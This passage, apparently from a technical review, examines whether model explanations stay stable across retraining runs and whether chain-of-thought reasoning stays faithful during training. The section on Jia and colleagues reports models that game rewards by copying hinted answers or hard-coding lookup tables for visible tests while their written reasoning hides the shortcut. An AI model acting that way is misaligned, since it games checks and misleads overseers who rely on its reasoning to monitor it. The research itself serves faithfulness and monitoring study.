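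A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the word "dull" and a printed running time always occur together in the training reviews. The model scores a review as w₁ for "dull" plus w₂ for the running time, and the loss is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = 4. Because the two features always have the same value, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays constant. A run that starts at (1, −1) therefore ends at (3, 1), and one that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (1, 3). Gradient×input gives "dull" 75 per cent of the attribution in the first run and 25 per cent in the second. Drift falls to zero in both runs, so the checkpoints from one run do not reveal the explanation reached by the other.

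More data can help, for instance by including reviews with only one of the two features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that larger samples increased the agreement between explanations, although better performance did not always come with better agreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that when tree-based and linear models make identical predictions, their explanations credit different features in more than a third of cases, and argues that more data would not close this gap. But retraining one kind of model could produce much less disagreement than comparing two kinds.

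### Sorting runs into groups

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, proposes a way to find out how many explanations a training procedure produces.

1. Train the same kind of model many times on the same data, varying only the seed or the settings that the developer considers acceptable.
2. Average each run's SHAP values over the test set, which gives one vector per run with one number per feature.
3. Scale every vector to length 1, so that the distance between two runs depends only on the angle between their vectors (their cosine similarity). Then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the runs into k groups, for each k from 2 to 8.
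4. Compute a silhouette score for each k. If a is a run's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). The average over all runs is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones.
5. Choose the k with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold τ, report a single group.

An invented example shows why it helps to look for groups among the runs rather than average them. A developer trains the film-review classifier 100 times and explains each model's prediction for the review "Two hours of dull dialogue, well acted (142 min)".

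| | Runs | "dull" | "142 min" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Group B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Average of all runs | 100 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Deleting the bracket does almost nothing in 60 runs and removes most of the evidence in the other 40. Someone who saw only the average would expect a moderate effect and would think the classifier relies mainly on "dull", with some help from the running time, but no run behaves like that. Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation".

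The clearest case of separate groups in the February 2026 version of the paper is a neural network trained on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Bensmail trained it 200 times on each of five splits of the data. Accuracy was about 85.3 per cent, and the method found two groups on every split. The paper measures the balance between the groups by entropy, which is 0 if all runs are in one group and 1 if the groups are equal in size. Entropy ranged from 0.925 to 0.977, which implies that the smaller group had 34 to 41 per cent of the runs. Capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one group and only weakly in the other.

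Two models, one from each group, gave the same person a probability of 0.500 with clearly different attributions. This example may not be typical, because a person at exactly 0.500 is the hardest to classify.

The same architecture and training procedure produced only one group on Breast Cancer Wisconsin, a set of 569 tumours with 30 measurements each. Bensmail doesn't report the number of runs or the accuracy for this network. Still, the contrast suggests that the dataset matters a great deal, and that a developer can't tell from the architecture alone whether retraining would change the explanation.

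The procedure described in the January version can split a single group of runs in two, so anyone copying it should be careful. It subtracts the average explanation from each vector before scaling the result to length 1. Suppose there are only two features, with shares that add up to one, and the first feature's share varies between runs in a single bell curve from 0.40 to 0.60. After subtraction, a run at 0.51 becomes (0.01, −0.01), which scaling turns into (0.71, −0.71). A run at 0.60 ends up at the same point, and every run below the average ends up at the opposite one, so the silhouette score is a perfect 1. Bensmail's description of the January experiments mentions only the scaling, so they may not have included the subtraction. If the Adult analysis did include it, a single broad group of runs could have produced two groups of roughly these sizes.

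### Groups that follow a setting

The results for logistic regression are harder to interpret. The model converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and its setting C determines how lightly training penalises large weights. Each value of C has exactly one best set of weights, and Bensmail's solver finds it without randomness. The runs therefore differed only in C, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. The January version reports 1,000 runs on each of ten splits, for the breast cancer data and for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

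| | Groups | Silhouette score | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 2 on seven splits, 3 on three | 0.54–0.65 | 95.6–97.7% |
| COMPAS | 2 on all ten | 0.82–0.83 | 67.1–69.4% |

On one breast cancer split, the 556 runs with C up to about 1.7 gave more weight to measurements of size, such as the worst radius. The other 444 gave much more weight to features such as the error in fractal dimension. Bensmail counts this as multiplicity because developers routinely try several values of C, but acknowledges that there is only one explanation when C is fixed.

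Varying C is better described as changing the model, because a different C means a different objective with a different solution. The training itself is not unstable. The sizes of the groups also result from the developer's choices. On the logarithmic scale that Bensmail used for C, 1.68 lies 55.6 per cent of the way from 0.01 to 100, which is why 556 of the 1,000 runs fell below it. The smaller COMPAS group, with about 134 runs, contains the runs with C below roughly 0.034. If the range had started at 0.1, that group would have been empty. In the control experiment, fixing C at 1 produced a single group on every split, which was almost inevitable because the experiment trained the same model 1,000 times.

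The breast cancer groups may not be separate either. Bensmail describes the explanations as moving along a smooth curve as C increases, and k-means will divide a curve into groups whether or not it has a gap. Points spaced evenly along a straight line score about 0.63 when split into halves and 0.59 when split into thirds. The breast cancer explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.608 for two groups and 0.566 for three. The comparison is rough because the real curve bends, but these scores are no evidence of a gap.

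The threshold τ therefore matters a lot, and Bensmail gives no value for it. According to the January version, the conclusions hold for reasonable values, but the appendix it refers to only points to the code repository. With τ at 0.50, all ten breast cancer splits have more than one group. At 0.60 only six do, and at 0.65 none does. The COMPAS result would hold at all three thresholds, though its groups still follow C.

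If software picks C automatically and many values give nearly the same accuracy, the next retraining could pick a very different value and change the explanation. A developer can prevent this by fixing C, but that doesn't help when the runs differ only in their seed.

### Random seeds in a language model

CamemBERT, the French language model from the first section, provides a cleaner test because only the seed differed between its 200 training runs. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert kept 100 models with statistically similar accuracy. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy of 90 per cent, models could differ by up to 1.9 points and would still count as similar. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the models' predictions, but only for texts that all 100 models put in the same class.

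Their main question was how to quantify the disagreement. An earlier proposal was a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is how much the average relevance varies from word to word, and the noise is how much each word's relevance varies from seed to seed, averaged over the words. The invented scores below show why this ratio is not enough.

| | dull | well | hours | acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
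| First pair, run 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| First pair, run 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second pair, run 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Second pair, run 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The runs in the first pair agree completely about which words matter more, while those in the second pair disagree. Each word's average score and spread are the same in both pairs, so the signal-to-noise ratios are identical. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer to correlate each run's explanation with the average explanation. Both correlations are 1 in the first pair, compared with 0.32 and 0.80 in the second. Bogaert and colleagues also recommend box plots of individual words, because correlation ignores a constant added to every word's score.

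They compute the average from 90 per cent of the runs and correlate it with the remaining 10 per cent, so that no run is compared with an average that includes it. They repeat this ten times, convert each correlation r to arctanh(r), and average the results. The conversion brings the values closer to a normal distribution and gives a simple confidence interval.

This single number can still mask two groups of runs. In the film-review example with 100 runs, treating the other words as one entry, the correlation with the average is 0.88 for every run in group A and −0.57 for every run in group B. The combined figure is 0.52, which looks like moderate noise with no distinct groups. A scatter plot of the 100 correlations, like the one Bogaert and colleagues draw for their models, would show the split. They leave open whether their models' explanations contain such clusters.

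Training fewer parameters made the explanations more consistent. When CamemBERT's pre-trained layers were frozen and only the final classifier was trained, the seven highest-scoring words in one 51-word text came from the same ten words across all 100 seeds. With full fine-tuning, most of the words in the text reached the top seven for at least one seed. Some texts are also harder to explain consistently than others. In the master's thesis *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) found unstable explanations for synthetic texts that contained no words typical of either class. On real texts, however, task difficulty did not determine how stable the explanations were.

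### Training choices that keep models closer together

In the two-weight model, weight decay would lead every run to the same explanation, with two equal weights. It shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step, so it also shrinks the difference between the two, and nothing in the data restores that difference. Deep networks have many minima, so weight decay can't guarantee a single explanation there, but it may still reduce the disagreement between runs.

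Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied a related problem, retraining on slightly different data. They derive a limit on how far the parameters can move. Apart from a small constant, it is

√(L × d/γ),

where L measures how sensitive the first model is to its input, d is the distance between the two datasets and γ is the strength of the weight decay. A second result limits the change in the explanation (here the gradient of the output with respect to the input) to the parameter movement times a factor that grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. The derivation assumes that training always returns a unique minimum, which leaves out the Rashomon effect.

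They tested the predictions on small five-layer networks. In the experiment below, the models predicted whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The first model trained on data from before 2012, and the second trained from scratch on the full dataset. Softplus is a smooth version of the activation function ReLU, and a lower β makes it smoother.

| Weight decay | Activation | Change in parameters | Change in input gradients |
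|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 3.97 | 0.295 |
| 0.001 | ReLU | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | ReLU | 1.79 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 |
| 0.001 | softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 |

The fifty-fold drop in gradient change at the highest weight decay exaggerates the gain in stability, because strong weight decay makes a model's gradients smaller overall. Differences between gradients then shrink even if the models still differ in which features matter. But on a loan dataset, the leading features and their signs also matched more closely across models when weight decay was stronger and activations were smoother, so smaller gradients can't be the whole explanation.

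The effect of training time is the most relevant result for someone with saved checkpoints. On the loan data, the longer the first model had trained, the more its explanations differed from those of the retrained models. When the first model was trained for 60 epochs, the retrained models came closest to it after about 20 epochs and then moved away. Drift within each run can therefore fall while the runs grow further apart. Lowering the learning rate faster kept the runs closer together, presumably because parameters that have stopped changing can't diverge further.

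Meyer and colleagues gave the first and retrained models the same random initialisation, so they did not measure disagreement between seeds. They advise using as much weight decay and as smooth an activation as accuracy allows, and fine-tuning the old model instead of starting again. This advice may well help with different seeds too, but that needs a separate test.

Changing the explainer had an even larger effect. With plain input gradients, only 1 per cent of loan applicants had the same top five features, with the same signs, before and after retraining. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input, 90 per cent did. SmoothGrad may capture what the two models have in common, or it may blur a real difference between them.

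### What disagreement does and does not undermine

Explanations that differ between runs may still each be faithful to their own model. The two-weight runs that ended at (3, 1) and (1, 3) produced different models, so an explainer that gave both the same attribution would be wrong about at least one. Given a review with a running time but without the word "dull", the first model scores it 1 and the second scores it 3. Equally accurate models can also disagree badly on individual cases in practice. For one benign tumour in Bensmail's logistic regression experiment, a model from one group gave a 15 per cent probability of malignancy and a model from the other gave 99.9 per cent.

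This reply is correct within limits. Someone auditing one saved checkpoint that will stay in use unchanged needs an explanation of that checkpoint and can ignore the runs that nobody deployed.

When explanations differ between runs, some of them may be unfaithful to their models. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that the gradients of ordinary networks carry little structure unless training enforces smoothness. If so, two gradient maps could differ for reasons that have little to do with how the models decide. A single network may also have more than one correct explanation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* builds on earlier work showing that several circuits, or subsets of a network's connections, can reproduce the same network's behaviour.

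Disagreement between runs undermines conclusions that reach beyond one model. A researcher who uses one run's attributions to decide which tumour measurements matter biologically may be reporting an effect of the seed or the choice of C. Advice based on an explanation can also become outdated when the model is retrained. Meyer and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for rejection and works to raise it, but the retrained model puts more weight on the credit score. In the invented film-review case, a company that said its classifier "judges reviews by what they say about the dialogue" would be right about 60 of its 100 possible classifiers.

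A handful of extra runs is enough to detect a common alternative but not a rare one. Five runs would miss a group that makes up 40 per cent of runs about 8 per cent of the time, and one that makes up 13 per cent about half the time. For models too large to retrain from scratch, Bensmail suggests repeating only the fine-tuning, or sampling checkpoints. Repeating the fine-tuning tests whether that stage leads to the same explanation each time, but sampling checkpoints from a single run does not, because if that run has settled on "dull", all its late checkpoints will point to "dull".

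## Whether faithfulness rises or falls as training continues

A rationale that stays the same across every retraining could still be wrong about how the model reaches its answers. Faithfulness may not improve steadily with training, so the last checkpoint may not have the most faithful rationales. In a few experiments, researchers have measured something close to faithfulness at many checkpoints of a single run. It recovered from an early dip in one experiment, collapsed in another and levelled off in a third. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

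### Right answers with wrong steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on puzzles with known answers and known reasoning steps. The models had 12 layers and trained for up to 200,000 training steps on facts about 1,000 invented entities. In the comparison task, the model writes a trace that lists each entity's value for some attribute, then names the entity with the highest or lowest value. For the tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe, the correct output would be "65, 72, 68, Bob". The training data contained every individual fact, but only comparisons among 900 of the entities. The tests used comparisons among the other 100, so the model had to apply a familiar procedure to new cases.

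The trace–answer gap is

gap = share of correct answers − share of outputs with both a correct answer and a correct trace.

If 80 per cent of outputs have a correct answer and 55 per cent have both a correct answer and a correct trace, the 25-point gap is the share of outputs with a correct answer but an incorrect trace.

The gap on new cases was near zero at the start of training, when the model could get neither the traces nor the answers right. It widened as answers improved before complete outputs did, then closed late in training. By the end of training on the largest dataset, 95 per cent of traces for three-entity comparisons were correct, so the gap was at most about 5 points. With more entities to compare, the gap grew larger and closed later. Pengmei and colleagues describe the gap as a transient phase of unfaithfulness, in which the model has found a shortcut to the answer, and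 they recommend longer training so that traces and answers can align.

However, the gap measures agreement with a reference trace, so it can appear even in a model that relies completely on its own trace. Suppose a model always names the entity with the highest value it has written, but gets each value right only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise writes a random one. With three entities, the whole trace is right in 51 per cent of cases, but the answer is right in about 82 per cent, because a wrong value often leaves the same entity with the highest value. The gap is 30 points, although every answer follows from its trace. With five entities, it would be about 43 points. As the model learned the values, the gap would close, as it did in the experiment.

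Accuracy on the intermediate steps rose faster than accuracy on the answers, which is some evidence of a real mismatch between them. If more traces than answers are right, some answers must be wrong despite a correct trace, so the model can't always have taken its answer from the trace. But the gap includes only the opposite error, a correct answer after an incorrect trace.

Some of the larger gap for sorting, where the model has to put entities in order, may also come from the scoring. The answer score gives partial credit for each entity in the right place, while a complete output presumably has to be entirely correct. A model that writes a perfect trace and then places one of three entities correctly would therefore add a third of a case to the gap.

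A closed gap doesn't show that a model uses its trace to produce the answer, either. Pengmei and colleagues also examined which tokens' internal representations were critical to the answer. They found no clear connection between particular tokens and the answer in the models that wrote traces for comparison and sorting. They did find one for composition, in which the model follows a chain of relations, such as from a person to an employer, then to its headquarters and then to a country. The comparison and sorting models may still have used their traces, because examining single tokens can miss information that several tokens carry together.

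The gap is least informative on the intersection task, in which the model has to find the one entity that satisfies several conditions. Its trace lists the candidates for each condition, and in some versions it also counts how often each candidate appears. These are the results on new cases with two conditions:

| Order of the output | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| List, answer | 100% | 1% |
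| List, count, answer | 93% | 1% |
| Count, list, answer | 2% | 1% |

In the middle row, 93 per cent of the intermediate steps are right but almost every answer is wrong. Only 1 per cent of answers are right in each of the three rows, so the gap can't exceed 1 point. Someone who plotted only the gap would conclude that all three models were almost perfectly faithful. A developer who uses this measure should therefore also plot the opposite error, the share of outputs with a correct trace and a wrong answer.

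### Accuracy that hides a loss of responsiveness

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested whether a model's answers change when the facts that determine them are edited. They mainly studied COCONUT, a training method that gradually moves reasoning out of text. The model starts by writing every step in words. Every five epochs, the method removes one more written step from the training examples, and the model feeds one of its hidden states (the vectors it computes internally) back to itself in place of the next word. After 30 epochs, up to six steps are hidden.

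The test questions came from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. Here is an invented example: "Every dax is a fep. Every fep is a zorp. Every zorp is a blick. Is a dax a blick or a wug?" The real puzzles include many other statements. The edit changes one sentence. In this example, replacing "Every zorp is a blick" with "Every zorp is a wug" changes the correct answer from "blick" to "wug". A search program checked that the old answer no longer followed in each edited puzzle and that the new one did. This worked for 405 of 500 puzzles. In the other 95, a second route led to the original answer, so no single edit could change it.

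For an original puzzle x with correct answer A and its edited version x′ with correct answer B, counterfactual responsiveness is

P(answer to x′ is B | answer to x is A) = puzzles right in both versions / puzzles right in the original version.

After epoch 15, the GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) got 322 of the 405 original puzzles right. It answered the edited version correctly for 220 of those, so its responsiveness was 220/322 = 68.3 per cent. It kept the old answer for another 41 and gave an answer that was neither A nor B for the remaining 61. One epoch later, it got 339 originals right but answered the edited version correctly for only 128 of them, a responsiveness of 128/339 = 37.8 per cent.

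| Epoch | Hidden steps | Right on the original | Also right on the edited version | Kept the old answer | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 218 | 172 | 16 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 275 | 198 | 42 | 72.0% |
| 15 | 2 | 322 | 220 | 41 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 339 | 128 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 367 | 104 | 240 | 28.3% |
| 30 | 5 | 392 | 78 | 312 | 19.9% |
| 48 | 6 | 391 | 65 | 326 | 16.6% |

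Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent while responsiveness fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. The number of puzzles right in both versions also fell, so the drop in responsiveness isn't an effect of dividing by a growing number of correct answers. For 345 of the puzzles, Jin and colleagues also made an edit that left the answer unchanged. Accuracy on those rose to 96.8 per cent, so the model wasn't simply failing on edited text, although a model that ignored all edits would do well on those too. Two retrainings with other seeds showed the same sharp fall after epoch 15, and so did a larger Llama model when it reached the same stage.

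A model trained to answer without any reasoning was right on 80.2 per cent of the original puzzles but had a responsiveness of 0.3 per cent. The puzzles must therefore contain clues to the answer other than the chain of statements, and the edits leave these clues in place. COCONUT probably came to rely on the same clues as its written steps disappeared. CODI, which uses hidden steps from the beginning, had a responsiveness at or near zero for the first 18 epochs and reached only 3.8 per cent at its best checkpoint. The final checkpoints of both methods look unresponsive, and only the earlier ones show that COCONUT had once been responsive.

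To test whether hiding steps or more training caused the loss, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two hidden steps for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64 and 69 per cent, then dropped from 65 to 44 per cent in the first epoch with three hidden steps. On three-step puzzles, which had just lost their last written step, it fell from 63 to 25 per cent. This is good evidence that removing the text caused the loss.

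When a written step disappears, the hidden state that replaces it has no target of its own and is trained only through the words that come later. To repair this, Jin and colleagues trained each hidden state to predict the first token of the category that the missing step would have reached. In a shortened run from epoch 5, this raised final responsiveness from 10 to 30 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent. Mixing in earlier examples with written steps made no difference when all the reasoning was hidden. When the model could write out its later steps, the same mixing raised responsiveness from 10 to 53 per cent but lowered accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent. Responsiveness in all of these runs remained below the 72.5 per cent of a model that always wrote its steps.

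### Hidden states that matter more or less

Low responsiveness could mean that the hidden states had stopped influencing the answer, or that they still influenced it but didn't reflect the edit. To distinguish these possibilities, Jin and colleagues replaced all the hidden states with random noise and counted how often the answer changed. On ProsQA, this output change rate fell from 13.9 per cent at epoch 6 to zero at epoch 48.

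They then trained COCONUT separately on two versions of the same GSM8K arithmetic problems. As training continued, the output change rate fell from 31.6 to 10.1 per cent when the model chose between two answers, but rose from 64.1 to 87.4 per cent when it had to produce the number itself. One plausible reason is that a model can often choose between two given numbers without working out the solution, while producing the right number usually takes a calculation.

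The rise is weaker evidence than the fall because the intervention grew during training, from two replaced hidden states at the first checkpoint to six at the last. When Jin and colleagues inserted hidden states from other problems instead of noise, the rate for open answers rose only from 88.7 to 93.2 per cent. Neither trend describes counterfactual responsiveness, which they measured only on ProsQA.

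COCONUT's hidden steps can't be read, so its collapse doesn't predict what will happen to written chains of thought. The model that always wrote its steps is the better comparison, and its responsiveness stayed near 70 per cent for puzzles of every length throughout training. The test still applies to chains of thought, and so does the warning that accuracy can improve while responsiveness collapses. If a model writes that a dax is a blick because every zorp is a blick, but still answers "blick" when that reason is changed, the stated reason probably didn't determine the original answer.

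A high score is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because it doesn't show which part of the model produced the response. Jin and colleagues swapped hidden states between the original and edited versions of each puzzle, at epochs 15, 16 and 48. Only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, whether they swapped all the states or just the first two. At epoch 15 responsiveness was still 68 per cent, so the model was probably picking up the edit from the puzzle text and its remaining written steps.

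### Early gains that level off

Pengmei and colleagues gave the model every correct step to imitate. By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward a model for giving its real reasons. Researchers often test such models by inserting a cue into the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought describes that influence (*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, 2025). If a cue changes the answer to 40 questions and the chain of thought describes its influence in 10 of them, the score is 25 per cent.

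Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) examined how faithfulness changes during this kind of reinforcement learning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), faithfulness improved at first, then plateaued well before it was complete. The survey concludes that more of the same training won't produce reliable faithfulness, and it calls the cue test a narrow proxy.

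Interpreting a plateau in a cue score also requires the underlying counts. Suppose that at a later checkpoint the model follows the cue on only 16 questions and mentions it in 4 of those answers. The score is still 25 per cent, but the number of answers that follow the cue without mentioning it has fallen from 30 to 12.

Later work has partly explained the early gains. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied how faithfully and informatively chains of thought reflect the model's computation during reinforcement learning. They found that improvement depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. They also found that better reasoning performance didn't imply more transparency. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers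 depending more on the reasoning. If they are right, scores can rise even if the reasoning affects the answers no more than before.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured that dependence directly. They cut the reasoning off after each token k, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had given with its full reasoning of T tokens. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

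CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. If the answer is just as likely before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero. A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is the share of cases in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

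They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had already learned to follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. At the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18. The only tasks with reliable gains in both measures were those where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with high scores (a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR), so how a model reasons before this stage partly determines how it reasons afterwards.

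They interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model had settled on its answer before reasoning. But CIR also depends on when the answer becomes fixed. If the answer's probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 halfway through 1,000 tokens of reasoning, CIR is about half its maximum. If the model then adds 1,000 tokens of checking that change nothing, CIR drops to about a quarter of its maximum, though the answer depends on the same steps. A value just under 0.1 could come from a model that works out its answer in roughly the first tenth of its reasoning.

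A separate experiment makes their interpretation more convincing, because it suggests that the model could do without reasoning on the tasks where the measures were low. They trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones that didn't. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

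For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning when the model had seen no examples, but with 64 examples it rose to about 0.4 and SR rose to about 0.65. Accuracy also ended higher with more examples, at roughly 50 to 63 per cent compared with 30.

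Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures at similar accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) did not have the same success with a faithfulness reward for models that can decline to act. It argues that because the reward measured whether answers changed when the reasoning was disturbed, the model could earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever the content. CIR may have the same flaw, since cutting off the reasoning changes its form as well as its content. In CIR's favour, training on it also raised SR, which doesn't depend on how the trained model reacts to a cut.

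*FaithRL* (2026) tracked the share of faithful reasoning steps during training. The share did not improve meaningfully under GRPO, which compares several responses to the same problem, but it kept rising when the reward also depended on individual steps. A language model judged the steps on two mathematics tests by comparing each sentence with a known solution, so this measure has much the same limit as the trace–answer gap.

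Comparisons between finished models give mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the reasoning steps of OpenAI's o4-mini on GSM8K were necessary to its answers, compared with 54 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. But it inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that the model was not trained this way, which makes the argument partly circular. *RFEval* (2026) finds that post-training with reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. Finished models differ in data, size and much else, so neither paper's comparison can replace a comparison of checkpoints from one training run.

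### Rewards that rise while the shortcut goes unstated

Reinforcement learning can lead to a worse outcome than a plateau in faithfulness. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained models in settings where a shortcut earned the reward. The reward rose while the models' written reasoning omitted the shortcut.

In their arithmetic task, each prompt included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, and the guess was right 75 per cent of the time. Gemma3-1B, a small open model, reached about 75 per cent accuracy, which is what copying the guess would achieve. Over training, it followed wrong guesses increasingly often, but the guess still appeared in few of its chains of thought.

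In another task, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed some of the tests for the repaired program, and the model earned its reward by passing these. It learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. Its pass rate approached 100 per cent on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32 per cent on hidden ones. Its chain of thought described ordinary debugging and almost never revealed the lookup table. A 12-billion-parameter version behaved the same way.

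In the run most relevant to ordinary training, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on normal mathematics problems with no shortcut, and added wrong hints only when testing the checkpoints. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one. By contrast, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that faithfulness improved early in outcome-based training. The two experiments differ in model, data and type of cue, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

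Jia and colleagues suspected that standard training strengthens a direct route from prompt to answer that bypasses the reasoning. In the most successful of their four fixes, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates, and the reward stays the same. On normal mathematics problems, accuracy stayed the same and the model followed wrong hints about as often, but when it followed one, the hint appeared in its chain of thought about 90 per cent of the time. In the repair task, the model still wrote lookup tables, but they now usually appeared in its reasoning too.

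Some of these measures can overstate disclosure. For arithmetic, a chain of thought counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted number. Three quarters of the hints were correct, so a model that solved the problem correctly would usually write that number even if it never referred to the hint. A stronger test changed the number either in the prompt or in the chain of thought and compared the effects on the answer. Under standard training, the prompt's influence increasingly outweighed that of the chain of thought. With three of the four fixes, including the most successful one, the chain of thought had at least roughly as much influence as the prompt.

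Jia and colleagues also calculated the shares of the answer's gradient that fell on the prompt and on the reasoning. These shares largely agreed with the behavioural results. However, each share is a sum over tokens, so a longer chain of thought can get a larger share just by being longer. A plot of the shares across checkpoints should therefore include response length.

### Why the trajectories differ

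The table compares the trajectories and the main weakness of each measure.

| Study | What trained the reasoning | Course of the measure | When the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengmei and colleagues | Correct steps to imitate | Trace–answer gap opens, then closes | The gap is small when nearly all answers are wrong |
| Jin and colleagues | Correct steps, gradually removed | Responsiveness falls from 79% to 17% | Answers can follow an edit without using the reasoning steps |
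| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Reward for the answer | Faithfulness rises, then levels off | A model can mention one cue and omit other influences |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | Reward for the answer | CIR falls on 19 of 40 tasks | Extra checking lowers CIR |
| Jia and colleagues | Reward for the answer | Mentions of followed hints decline | A hinted number can appear for other reasons |

Whether faithfulness rises or falls seems to depend most on supervision of the steps. The trace–answer gap closed when the training data contained every correct step, and responsiveness collapsed once the data no longer contained them. Restoring a target for each step recovered some responsiveness, and a few dozen worked examples turned a falling CIR into a rising one. These experiments agree despite using different measures, which makes this the best-supported explanation. However, the intersection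 task shows that a model can learn to reproduce correct steps without using them.

How much a model loses by ignoring its reasoning depends on the task. In ProsQA, other clues were enough for 80 per cent accuracy without reasoning. But in the composition task of Pengmei and colleagues, models that answered directly got none of the new cases right, while those that wrote the steps got all of them right. The contrast between the two GSM8K formats fits this explanation, as does the finding that CIR rose reliably only where accuracy improved enormously. A developer can easily test this by training a copy to answer without reasoning. If the copy does just as well, the reward does little to make the original model use its reasoning.

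Two measures could disagree about whether faithfulness rose or fell during the same training run. A model that solves a problem early and then checks its work at length would have a low CIR but could respond perfectly to edits. A model that mentions every planted hint would score well on a cue test even if the rest of its reasoning had no effect. All of these tests are proxies, and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledged that it is unclear how much weight each one deserves. Applying all of these measures to the same checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves, but no one has done this yet.

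Chance differences between runs may account for some of the rest. In *Why2Speak*, three runs with the same reward but different seeds varied more than runs with different rewards. The fall in responsiveness after epoch 15 is better supported, since it appeared in all three GPT-2 runs, at 31, 45 and 39 points. Jin and colleagues trained only one model for each of the two GSM8K formats, so another pair of runs might not show such a clear contrast.

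## Whether explanations keep up when the model's behaviour changes

One way to improve a model's explanations is to work out the correct ones and fine-tune the model to give them. However, those explanations describe the model as it was before the fine-tuning. Suppose an early checkpoint of the film-review classifier relies on the running time, and a developer trains it to say so. If the same training makes it rely on the word "dull" instead, the model may still name the running time. Its explanation would then be out of date even though it showed no drift.

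In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations keep up when its behaviour changes. In their main experiments, the explanations mostly followed the behaviour, even though the labels never changed. This result depended on how they trained the model, and they can't yet fully explain why.

### Labels made by removing a cue

Each input contains a cue, a piece of text that might influence the answer. Guo and colleagues run the model on the input with the cue and again without it. If the model answers A with the cue and B without it, the explanation label is that the answer would change to B. If it answers B both times, the label is that the answer would stay B. They then train the model to give this label when given the full input and asked how removing the cue would affect its answer.

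They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks:

- multiple-choice questions, where the cue is a hint such as "Hint: A"
- verdicts on Reddit posts whose writers ask if they behaved badly, where the cue is an instruction placed before the post
- harmless and harmful requests, where the cue describes the user's role (a sex-education teacher, for example) and the model either refuses or complies.

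The training loss has two parts:

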